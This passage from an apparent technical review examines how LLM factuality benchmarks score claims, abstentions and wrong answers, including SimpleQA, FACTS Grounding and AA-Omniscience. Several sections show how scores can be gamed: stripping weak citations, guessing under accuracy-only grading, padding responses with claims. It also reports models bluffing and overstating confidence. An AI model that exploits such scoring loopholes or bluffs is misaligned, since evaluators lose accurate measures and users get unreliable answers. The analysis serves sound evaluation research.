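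A person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts against Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" and 31 of the "insufficient". Disagreements over "refuted" verdicts were usually about whether the evidence contradicted the claim or only failed to mention it.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements between the reviewer and the judge largely cancel out, because the reviewer labeled 37 claims as supported and the judge 33. But they cancel out only in a sample split equally among the three verdicts. In the real articles, supported verdicts outnumber refuted ones by more than 50 to 1, so errors among the supported verdicts matter most. If 4 in 33 of those are wrong throughout, the supported share of 68.4% loses about 8 points and regains at most 2 from corrections to the other verdicts, which leaves it at about 62% or a little lower.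 This estimate is rough because an error rate based on 33 verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%. The published totals also contain a mistake, since they list 24 claims that the reviewer considered refuted, although the reviewer agreed with 27 of the judge's refuted verdicts.

### Why a claim stays unresolved

A verdict of "insufficient evidence" can result from the response, the search, the sources or the judge, and the model is responsible for only some of these.

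| Cause | Example from the Harlow Bridge | Should it count against the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | "An expert praised the bridge" | Yes, unless the splitter removed the detail |
| Failed search | The 2012 report is online, but the search missed it | No |
| Silent sources | The reports don't name the firm that built the bridge | Yes, if the user restricted the model to the reports; otherwise report it separately |
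| Conflicting sources | Two copies of the 2012 report give different results | Only if the response presents one result as settled |
| Judge error | The judge has the 2012 report but doesn't use it | No |

Song and colleagues give the example of a vague claim that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019. Without a title or an author, neither an annotator nor a reader can tell which review is meant and check the claim, so it is fair to count the claim against the response. But if the response named the review and the splitter dropped the name, the evaluator caused the problem.

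Other claims were inconclusive because evidence was missing for a single part or link. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays inconclusive if the search results confirm the founder and the year but not the place. Asking the judge which part is unresolved shows what to search for next, and usually shows whether the claim is too vague to check or the evidence doesn't address it.

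Failed searches are harder to detect. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They used claims for which annotators had already identified the evidence, and checked whether that evidence was in the collection, among the search results, and in the final passages that the judge read. For 66 FEVER claims, searching all of Wikipedia by both keywords and similarity of meaning gave the judge a complete set of evidence for 54, while keyword search alone did so for 43.

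Real-world claims were much harder to trace. The AVeriTeC annotations cite web pages for 99 of the 100 claims, but the archived collections contained every cited page for only 39 of these. The combined search returned at least one passage from every cited page for just 6. The search didn't necessarily fail for the other 93, because other pages may have contained enough to settle some of them. Still, the results suggest that anyone evaluating claims on the web should consider whether the search missed evidence before blaming the model.

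How to score a claim that the sources neither support nor refute depends on the task. If a user asks for a summary of inspection reports and the model adds the builder's name, which the reports don't mention, the model has broken the instructions even if the name is correct. If the user asks an open question, the same sentence may be useful background, and marking it as false because the reports don't mention it would penalise the model even when the name is correct.

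In VeriScore's annotation, sources conflicted on only 7 of the 320 claims. AVeriTeC gives such claims a separate label, which seems right because more searching may never resolve the conflict. A response that reports the disagreement is well supported by the evidence, but one that presents a single side as settled fact omits the conflicting evidence.

People and judges can also be unsure how to interpret adequate evidence. Song and colleagues labeled a claim "inconclusive" when three annotators gave three different labels. For a test of factual recall with known answers, Cheng and colleagues gave their grader an extra label, "unknown", for cases where it couldn't determine whether a response matched the correct answer. They found that this made the grader more accurate. A fact-checking judge could use a similar label so that its uncertainty isn't mistaken for a gap in the evidence.

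### Partial credit and unsourced writing

Giving an unresolved claim partial credit q is a compromise between counting it as true and counting it as false. This works as an estimate if q is close to the fraction of such claims that are true. It causes problems when a writer, or a model in training, can choose which kind of unresolved claim to produce.

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A judge compares each claim with the sources it cites, and the factuality score is the average over all claims.

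| Verdict on a claim | Credit |
|---|---|
| A cited source fully supports it | 1 |
| A cited source partly supports it | 0.5 |
| It has no citation | 0.3 |
| It has citations, but the evaluator can't retrieve any of them | 0.25 |
| The evaluator can read a cited source, but none supports it | 0 |

"Unverifiable" here covers only claims whose sources the evaluator can't open. A claim gets 0 if its cited page loads but doesn't mention the matter. Jia and colleagues give some credit to claims with missing citations or unavailable pages, because neither contradicts the claim.

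Under these rules, removing a weak citation raises the score. Suppose a report makes ten claims, all with citations, and the sources support four of them. It scores 4/10, or 40 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. If the writer deletes the other six citations but keeps the claims, the score rises to (4 + 6 × 0.3)/10, or 58. A citation that might give no support raises the expected score only if its chance of full support is above 30%. A dead link earns 0.25, which is more than a real page earns if it doesn't support the claim.

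A report with no citations would score 30. In one of the paper's comparisons, on documents from the UN and the World Health Organization, the open-source research tool GPT Researcher averaged 27.6, so it would have scored higher with every citation removed. Nomad averaged 50.9 and OpenAI's o3-deep-research averaged 74.5. Removing all citations would have lowered both of these scores, though removing only the worst ones might have raised either.

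An uncited claim should arguably score higher than a badly cited one, because a citation that doesn't support its claim misleads the reader. An evaluator could do this by giving uncited claims 0 and claims with misleading citations a negative score. Removing a bad citation would still raise a report's score, but a report without sources would score 0, and adding unsourced sentences would never raise a positive average.

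Jia and colleagues' second measure, which covers only numbers, is stricter about missing citations. A number with no source anywhere gets 0, and one whose source the evaluator can't open gets 0.1. But it also gives 0.5 to a number that appears in an earlier section of the report, to avoid penalising repetition. As the measure is described, an invented figure would get 0 the first time and 0.5 each time a later section repeated it.

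Scoring the two questions separately would avoid most of this. One score can count the claims that have a working citation supporting them, and another can count the claims that an independent search supports, whatever the report cites. A true but unsourced claim then counts toward the second score but not the first.

### "Insufficient" verdicts when the evidence was there

Besides giving unverified claims too much credit, judges make the mistake of returning "insufficient" when the evidence they have is enough to support or refute the claim.

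In the main part of their study, Pavlíček and colleagues made the search almost trivial, so that any remaining errors would come from later steps. Each collection held only passages that annotators had marked as relevant. The judge, a small open model called Qwen 3.5 9B, answered "not enough information" for 30 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims. This was correct for six of them. Annotators had labelled 19 of the others as refuted, four as supported and one as having conflicting evidence. The judge had received the complete evidence for 22 of these 23 refuted or supported claims.

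Many of these verdicts came from four validation rules that a program applied after the judge answered. The program replaced any verdict that failed a rule with "not enough information". For example, a "supported" verdict needed at least one passage that the judge had individually marked as supporting the claim. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Across all 293 claims in the study, including those from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong both before and after.

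The worst rule looked for reporting words such as "said" or "declared" and then checked whether the evidence established who had said what. It overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. In one case, the program applied the rule to a claim about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria because it parsed "states" as a verb.

Another rule detected real errors but could only change the verdict to "not enough information". In five cases, it detected that the judge had entered "supported" after concluding in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. Deriving the verdict from the judge's assessments of the individual passages would have given the right answer in all five. A validation rule would probably do less damage if it sent the claim back for a second judgment.

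The judge also abstained in cases where the rules did not cause it to. Four of the AVeriTeC claims came from satirical or fabricated news sites. The annotators labelled these "refuted" because of their source, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. In four other cases, it didn't take a simple step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. The judge's reason for abstaining on the satirical or fabricated claims is at least arguable, so some of these abstentions may reflect a stricter standard of proof rather than a mistake.

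Larger models didn't reliably do better. In a separate test, ten judges read identical passages for 215 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. Each judge returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 claims. Qwen 3.5 9B had the lowest count, 17, compared with 28 for a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family. Nobody had confirmed that these passages contained enough evidence to judge the claims, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

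The same small judge made the opposite error when it searched all of Wikipedia. With the small collection, where the search often found nothing on the subject, it was right on 24 of 34 FEVER claims labelled "not enough information". With all of Wikipedia it was right on only 6, mostly because it reached a definite verdict from pages that were related but, according to the labels, not sufficient. A judge's rate of "insufficient" verdicts therefore depends partly on the evidence it receives.

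The samples are small, and Pavlíček and colleagues had used the 293 claims while developing the system. Repeating a run with identical inputs also changed 20 of the 293 verdicts. That variation doesn't explain the harm from the validation rules, because the figures before and after applying them come from the same replies.

Wrong "insufficient" verdicts matter most when the score excludes claims judged insufficient. On the AVeriTeC claims, excluding them would remove 19 of the 66 refuted claims (29%) and 4 of the 21 supported ones (19%), so the score would lose a larger share of false claims than of true ones. If insufficient claims counted as false instead, the judge's mistakes on the 19 refuted claims wouldn't show in the score, because refuted claims also count as false. These percentages won't apply to ordinary model responses, since fact-checkers chose the AVeriTeC claims to investigate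 and most of them are false. Even so, they are a good reason to have someone check a sample of insufficient verdicts before deciding how to score them.

### Short and evasive answers

Because precision rewards brevity, a response can protect its score by keeping to a few safe statements and omitting everything the user needed.

The effect is stronger if one unsupported claim fails the whole response, as in FACTS Grounding. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A response with 5 claims passes 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but one with 40 claims passes only 45%, even though each of its claims is just as likely to be supported.

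VeriScore counters this by combining precision (P) with its recall term (R), in a score that Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE:

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R) if S > 0, and 0 if S = 0.

For example, two responses answer the same question, and full recall is set at 20 supported claims (K = 20). Response A makes three safe statements, while response B answers in detail and includes six claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

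| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (T) | 3 | 24 |
| Supported claims (S) | 3 | 18 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| F1@K | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Precision ranks A first and F1@K ranks B first, by a wide margin.

The formula has its own incentive problem. While S is below K, it simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. For response B that threshold is 0.41, so even a claim that is more likely to fail the check than pass it can raise the expected score. Once S reaches K, recall can't increase, and an extra claim helps only if its chance of being supported is greater than the share of claims supported so far.

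K doesn't depend on the question, either. It is a median for the whole domain, so a question that needs one sentence has the same K as one that needs a page, and a group of wordy models raises K for every model. Recall also counts any supported claim, relevant or not.

A list of required facts fixes this if someone is willing to write one for each question. In FACTS Multimodal, which tests answers to questions about images, people wrote such lists for about 1,500 questions. Cheng and colleagues count a response as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% of responses against 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%). The test does not penalize extra claims that nothing contradicts, so it in effect sets q = 1 for them. This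 is less of a problem than in DeepEval, because an evasive response fails on coverage.

FACTS Grounding has no such list. Instead, its first stage disqualifies evasive responses, which then count as inaccurate. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. A response that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded in the financial report, but it gives no reasons.

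The disqualifications lowered models' averaged scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gap between the two was smaller than the margins of error both before and after the disqualifications, so the change in first place is weak evidence of which model is better.

The first stage probably misses many evasive responses, since a response passes if even one of the three judges is lenient. The judges were also right only 67% to 70% of the time on 450 responses with human labels. Their error rates imply that two-thirds of those responses belonged to one category, so always choosing that category would have been right almost as often.

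The second version of the benchmark, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2025, keeps the first stage and the prompts but changes the judge models and their prompt. Its best score was 74.2%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, well below the 83.6% that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental reached on the first version. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse on the same prompts. The new judges are probably stricter, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

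## Choosing the penalty for wrong answers relative to abstentions

FACTS Grounding counts an evasive response as inaccurate, so declining to answer costs a model as much as getting the answer wrong. Most tests of short factual questions work the same way. When a question has a known answer, however, a designer can score a wrong answer below an abstention, and the size of that difference determines how sure a model should be before it answers. (Questions that have no answer raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

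Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 |

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so A beats B 60% to 50%, even though A makes four times as many mistakes. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

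Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Developers choose and tune models to do well on tests scored this way, so the models keep guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so an invented answer may score higher than "I don't know". Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing.

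The arithmetic is certain, but it's less clear how much of current models' guessing it explains. The paper offers a theoretical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but it doesn't test the effect of changing the grading during training.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested two OpenAI models much like A and B on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. When the instructions said that mistakes carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and had the higher accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. It had looked less knowledgeable in the first test only because it declined more often. With the new instructions, it attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred and gained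 about 6 correct answers, so it had been right to decline most of them.

### Turning a confidence threshold into a penalty

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, when p > L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. A designer who wants models to answer only when they are more than t likely to be right can solve for the penalty:

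L = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 |

The ranking flips at t = 0.25. If B is a more cautious version of A, its 10 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones mean that it declined 40 questions on which A was right a quarter of the time. Attempting those questions raises the score only if t is below 0.25. At t = 0.9, both models score below 0, which is the score for always abstaining. For o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the ranking flips at about t = 0.08, so almost any penalty would reverse their accuracy ranking.

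A designer can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving a correct answer 1 point, an abstention t points and a wrong answer 0. At t = 0.75, B scores 50 + 40 × 0.75 = 80 and A scores 60. Subtracting 75 from each and dividing by 0.25 converts these to the table's scores of 20 and −60. This version is easier to explain to a model or a person, but a system that declines every question would get 75 out of 100, which looks like a good mark.

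Anyone copying penalties from the 2025 paper should check them against the formula. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, the figure the 2026 paper uses. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

### Earlier versions in pattern recognition and exams

In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the same rule for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. In its simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong classification, 0 for a correct one and d for a rejection. If a classification has probability p of being correct, its expected penalty is 1 − p, so the system should reject the input whenever 1 − p is greater than d. This means answering only when p is greater than 1 − d, so a rejection penalty of 0.25 corresponds to t = 0.75.

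Examiners use the same idea when they deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list exams that have penalised errors or given partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the Mathematical Association of America's AMC tests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE in the United States. For a multiple-choice question with k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) makes t equal to 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a mark. This makes blind guessing pointless, but a student who can rule out one option should still guess. An evaluator who wants a model to answer only when it is fairly sure therefore needs a much larger penalty.

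Exam instructions normally explain the marking scheme, whereas most earlier tests that penalised language models for errors didn't tell the models about the penalty.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose adding the confidence threshold, t, and the points to every question. Each question would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They want developers to add this to existing tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because extra hallucination tests get less attention than the main leaderboards.

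When models aren't told the penalty for wrong answers, their ranking depends on the value the evaluator chose, since a high penalty favours models that abstain often and a low one favours models that rarely do. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how often it abstains, so the same model can do well at every penalty level. Comparing its accuracy and error rates at several levels shows whether it adjusts correctly.

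In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this with four models on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing stated (without / with check) | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
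| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check made every model less accurate, so a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score. It also helped slightly when the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, but in that case the model used the check to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

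Stating the penalty raised all four scores even without the check, so the models did respond to it, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the check and would have done better by declining every question. Newer models may respond better to a stated penalty.

### SimpleQA's three grades and its F-score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the test used in these experiments. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer that shouldn't change over time. A second person answered each question independently, and the developers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

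A judge compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the men's 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer even though it hedges. A response that tells the user to look it up online is not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two.

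To get a single number, they combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, N questions and a attempts, these shares are c/N and c/a, and their harmonic mean is

F = 2/(N/c + a/c) = 2c/(N + a).

Model A scores 120/200 = 0.60 and model B scores 100/160 = 0.625, so B wins narrowly.

Like F1@K, the formula can reward a guess that is more likely to be wrong than right. If a guess has probability p of being right, it adds 1 to a and an expected p to c. The expected score is then 2(c + p)/(N + a + 1), which is higher than the current score F when p > c/(N + a) = F/2.

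Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score always rewards a guess that is more than 50% likely to be right. The exact threshold is lower than that for any model that isn't perfect, and it is lowest for the models that know least. Three of the eight models they tested show the effect:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Guessing pays above | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
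| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | 19% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | 18% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | 4% | −14.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku could have raised its F-score by guessing when it had a 5% chance of being right. The F-score also ranks GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer reverses the order. With that penalty, all eight models would have scored lower than a model that always abstains.

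The paper suggests a fixed penalty as the alternative without this loophole, and gives 9 as an example. But errors in the reference answers limit how high the penalty can usefully be, because a test can't reliably enforce a threshold higher than the accuracy of its answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have a real problem, such as two defensible answers. If a model that knew everything were marked wrong on all of those, it would score 97 − 3 × 9 = 70 at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 99, which corresponds to t = 0.99, it would score −200, far worse than a model that declined every question.

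### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a fixed penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools. With c correct, w wrong and N questions, the score is

100 × (c − w)/N.

Abstentions count as 0, and so do partly correct answers, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. The threshold is therefore 0.5. The prompt doesn't include the threshold, only a statement that it is better for the model to admit it doesn't know than to give a wrong answer.

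The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. Model A scores 20 on the index with a hallucination rate of 40/40 = 100%, and model B scores 40 with a rate of 10/50 = 20%.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth, scoring 0. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the joint-highest accuracy, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%, giving it an index of about −10. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked higher, with an index of about −6, because its hallucination rate was only 26%, even though its accuracy was 16%, less than half of GPT-5's.

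Scores have risen a great deal since then. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Comparisons over time are only approximate, because Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised question set in October that replaces some questions that were public or too easy.

The choice of penalty still matters at this level. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank first on accuracy alone, at 68%, but its index of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was no higher than 66%, the third-best figure, so it got at most about 12% wrong. With the same answers and a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 30.

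The hallucination rate alone is a misleading measure of quality, because a model can reach 0% by declining to answer every question. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can also lower a model's score when it learns something. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to "non-hallucination". If that means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with 68% correct, 22% wrong and 10% declined would be penalized for turning one percentage point of abstentions into correct answers. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the overall index. But the hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, because there would be fewer questions that the model didn't get right, and this would subtract 0.11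 points. The overall score would fall slightly even though the model made no new mistakes. The original index, c − w, doesn't have this problem.

### Using the score as a training reward

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards for training a model with GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each question and those that score above the group's average are reinforced. The binary reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. The ternary reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

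The binary reward quickly reduced abstentions to nearly zero, while the model kept abstaining on some questions under the ternary reward. This is more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than their survey of benchmarks, because it shows that training a model with right-or-wrong grading stops it from admitting ignorance. The ternary reward also didn't push the model towards abstaining on every question. When a group of responses included an abstention and at least one correct answer, abstentions became less common as training went on.

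Training can still reinforce abstaining when one of the model's responses is correct. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, of which one is correct, six are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is (1 − 6)/8 = −0.625, so training reinforces the abstention, whose reward of 0 is above average. With these rewards, an abstention scores above average whenever fewer than half of the attempted answers are correct, which is the same 0.5 threshold as before.

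The same arithmetic suggests how training can collapse into constant abstention. KnowRL gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives +1, 0 and −2, so the penalty is 2 and answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time at the start of training and can't yet tell which answers are right. Its average reward is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 for answering and 1 for declining, so it does best by declining everything. If all its responses to a question become refusals, they all get the same reward. No response is then above average, so a method like GRPO can't push the model back towards answering.

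The reward can't fully explain the collapse, because KnowRL collapsed only under some of the training settings Amatya and colleagues tried. Still, anyone training on a penalised score should track the answer rate as well as the reward, since the reward can rise while the model answers fewer questions. It may also help to start with a small penalty and raise it as the model learns which questions it can answer correctly.

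### Objections to a single penalty

Any single penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because no test can set the right one for every user. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone. Scoring by plain accuracy doesn't avoid the choice, because it sets the penalty at zero, which is a poor choice for most uses. Kalai and colleagues argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold supports objective grading if the instructions state it. A company testing a model for one purpose can choose a better penalty by estimating how much right answers help and wrong ones hurt. If a right answer saves an employee 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, the penalty is 3 and the threshold is 0.75.

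A model may also ignore the threshold, or try to follow it and fail. Kalai and colleagues found in 2026 that the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose in all but one case, so they don't ignore it. The models' negative scores at high penalties suggest that they overestimate how often they are right. Wei and colleagues also found in 2024 that models were consistently overconfident when they gave a percentage confidence for each answer. This makes a stated threshold more useful as a test, since following it requires a model to judge how likely its answers are to be right, which matters to users.

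A stronger version of this objection is that real users almost never state a threshold, so a model could do very well when the test states one and still bluff in ordinary conversation. The 2026 paper acknowledges that tests without stated penalties are more realistic in this respect. It seems sensible to run both kinds of test, since stating the penalty measures whether the model can control its guessing, and leaving it out measures what the model does by default.

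A single score also doesn't show how often a model answered. On a test of 100 questions with a penalty of 1, a score of 20 could come from 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, or from 20 correct answers and 80 abstentions. The first model would suit someone who can check every answer, but other users would be better served by the second. Publishing the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions solves this with no downside, and lets readers apply whatever penalty they like.

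The hardest objection to answer is that a flat zero for abstaining rewards avoidable ignorance. A model that declines to name the capital of France gets the same score as one that declines to answer an obscure question, and "I don't know" is a poor reply when the answer is in a file the user supplied. Jackson and colleagues considered cutting their penalty for wrong answers to 0.5 because always abstaining ranked so high. A model that got half the questions right and half wrong would then score 25 instead of 0.

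Deducting a small amount for every abstention is equivalent to lowering the penalty for errors, so it doesn't solve the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L and an abstention loses m, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than (L − m)/(1 + L). With L = 1 and m = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4 on every question. To discourage only avoidable abstentions, the designer has to know which ones they are. For example, an evaluator could deduct points for "I don't know" only when someone has confirmed that the answer is in the supplied file. With the complete Harlow Bridge file, the model would lose points for declining to say whether the bridge had failed, but not for declining to name the builder.

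### Curves of error against answer rate

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single penalty by plotting a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the share of attempted answers that are wrong (risk) changes with the share of questions the model answers (coverage).

To draw one, the evaluator has the model answer every question and gives each answer a confidence score. The evaluator then keeps only the most confident answers, works out the error rate, and repeats this with more and more of the answers included. If B is a cautious version of A, both are points on the same curve. The other two rows below are invented to complete it:

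| Answer rate | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 | 1 | 3% | 29 | 28 | **26** |
| 60% (model B) | 50 | 10 | 17% | 50 | **40** | 20 |
| 80% | 57 | 23 | 29% | 57 | 34 | −12 |
| 100% (model A) | 60 | 40 | 40% | **60** | 20 | −60 |

The best point depends on the penalty. With no penalty the model should answer everything, with a penalty of 1 it should answer 60% of the questions, and with a penalty of 3 only 30%. A user who knows the cost of a mistake can find the right setting from the curve without running the test again. If C is the answer rate and r is the error rate among answers, the score per question at threshold t is

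C × (1 − r/(1 − t)).

For model B at t = 0.5, this gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.167/0.5) = 0.40, which matches the table.

The curve also separates how much the model knows from how well its confidence identifies its mistakes, which a single score combines. At the right-hand end, the model answers every question, so the error rate there reflects how much it knows. The rest of the curve shows how the error rate changes when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. If its confidence were useless for identifying mistakes, the error rate would stay near 40% however few questions it answered.

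In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SABER, a RAG system that users can move along such a curve. It writes one answer from the model's memory and another from the retrieved passages. Two small predictors, trained on questions with known answers, use the model's internal activity to estimate whether each answer is right. If both estimates fall below a threshold, the system can abstain. Raising the threshold lowers both the answer rate and the risk of error, without retraining.

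Zhu and colleagues report that SABER's curve was better than that of every method that asked the model to judge its own reliability. They tested four fairly small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the predictors need labelled examples of each model's right and wrong answers. A company that can only send prompts to a commercial model can't read the model's internal activity, so it would need another confidence score. One option is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives its most common answer. When Wei and colleagues asked o1-preview each question 100 times, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched that answer's chance of being right.

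Some benchmarks report calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Calibration error can't replace the curve because, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Curves have practical drawbacks too. Two models' curves can cross, so there may be no overall winner for a leaderboard. The left-hand end is also unreliable on a small test. In the table, the 3% error rate comes from one mistake in 30 answers, and a second mistake would double it. Anyone who uses the curve to choose a confidence cut-off should check the error rate on new questions, because the cut-off that looks best on one set was probably partly lucky.

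## Scoring sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions

The scoring rules in the previous section are for sets in which every question has an answer, so they count every abstention as a missed answer. But users also ask questions that the available material can't answer, and then "I don't know" is the right reply. Suppose a user asks whether the Harlow Bridge failed an inspection, and the model declines to say. That reply is right if the model had only three of the five inspection reports and wrong if it had all five, so the scorer needs to know which reports the model had.

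There are four possible outcomes:

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | Good or bad answer, which needs a quality score | Missed answer |
| Unanswerable question | Invented answer | Correct abstention |

A claim of absence counts as an answer here. Given three reports, a model that responds "No failure is on record anywhere" has invented an answer, and an evaluator that mistakes this for an abstention will reward it as a correct abstention.

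### SQuAD 2.0 and the always-abstain baseline

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was an early test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. In its predecessor, every question had an answer in an accompanying paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most relevant. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to stay on topic and to have a tempting wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling, which the paragraph mentions but doesn't name. The tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph mentions next.

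The tempting answers made the test much harder. The best system scored 67.6 out of 100 on the development questions, but 83.0 and 89.6 on two sets whose unanswerable questions were produced automatically.

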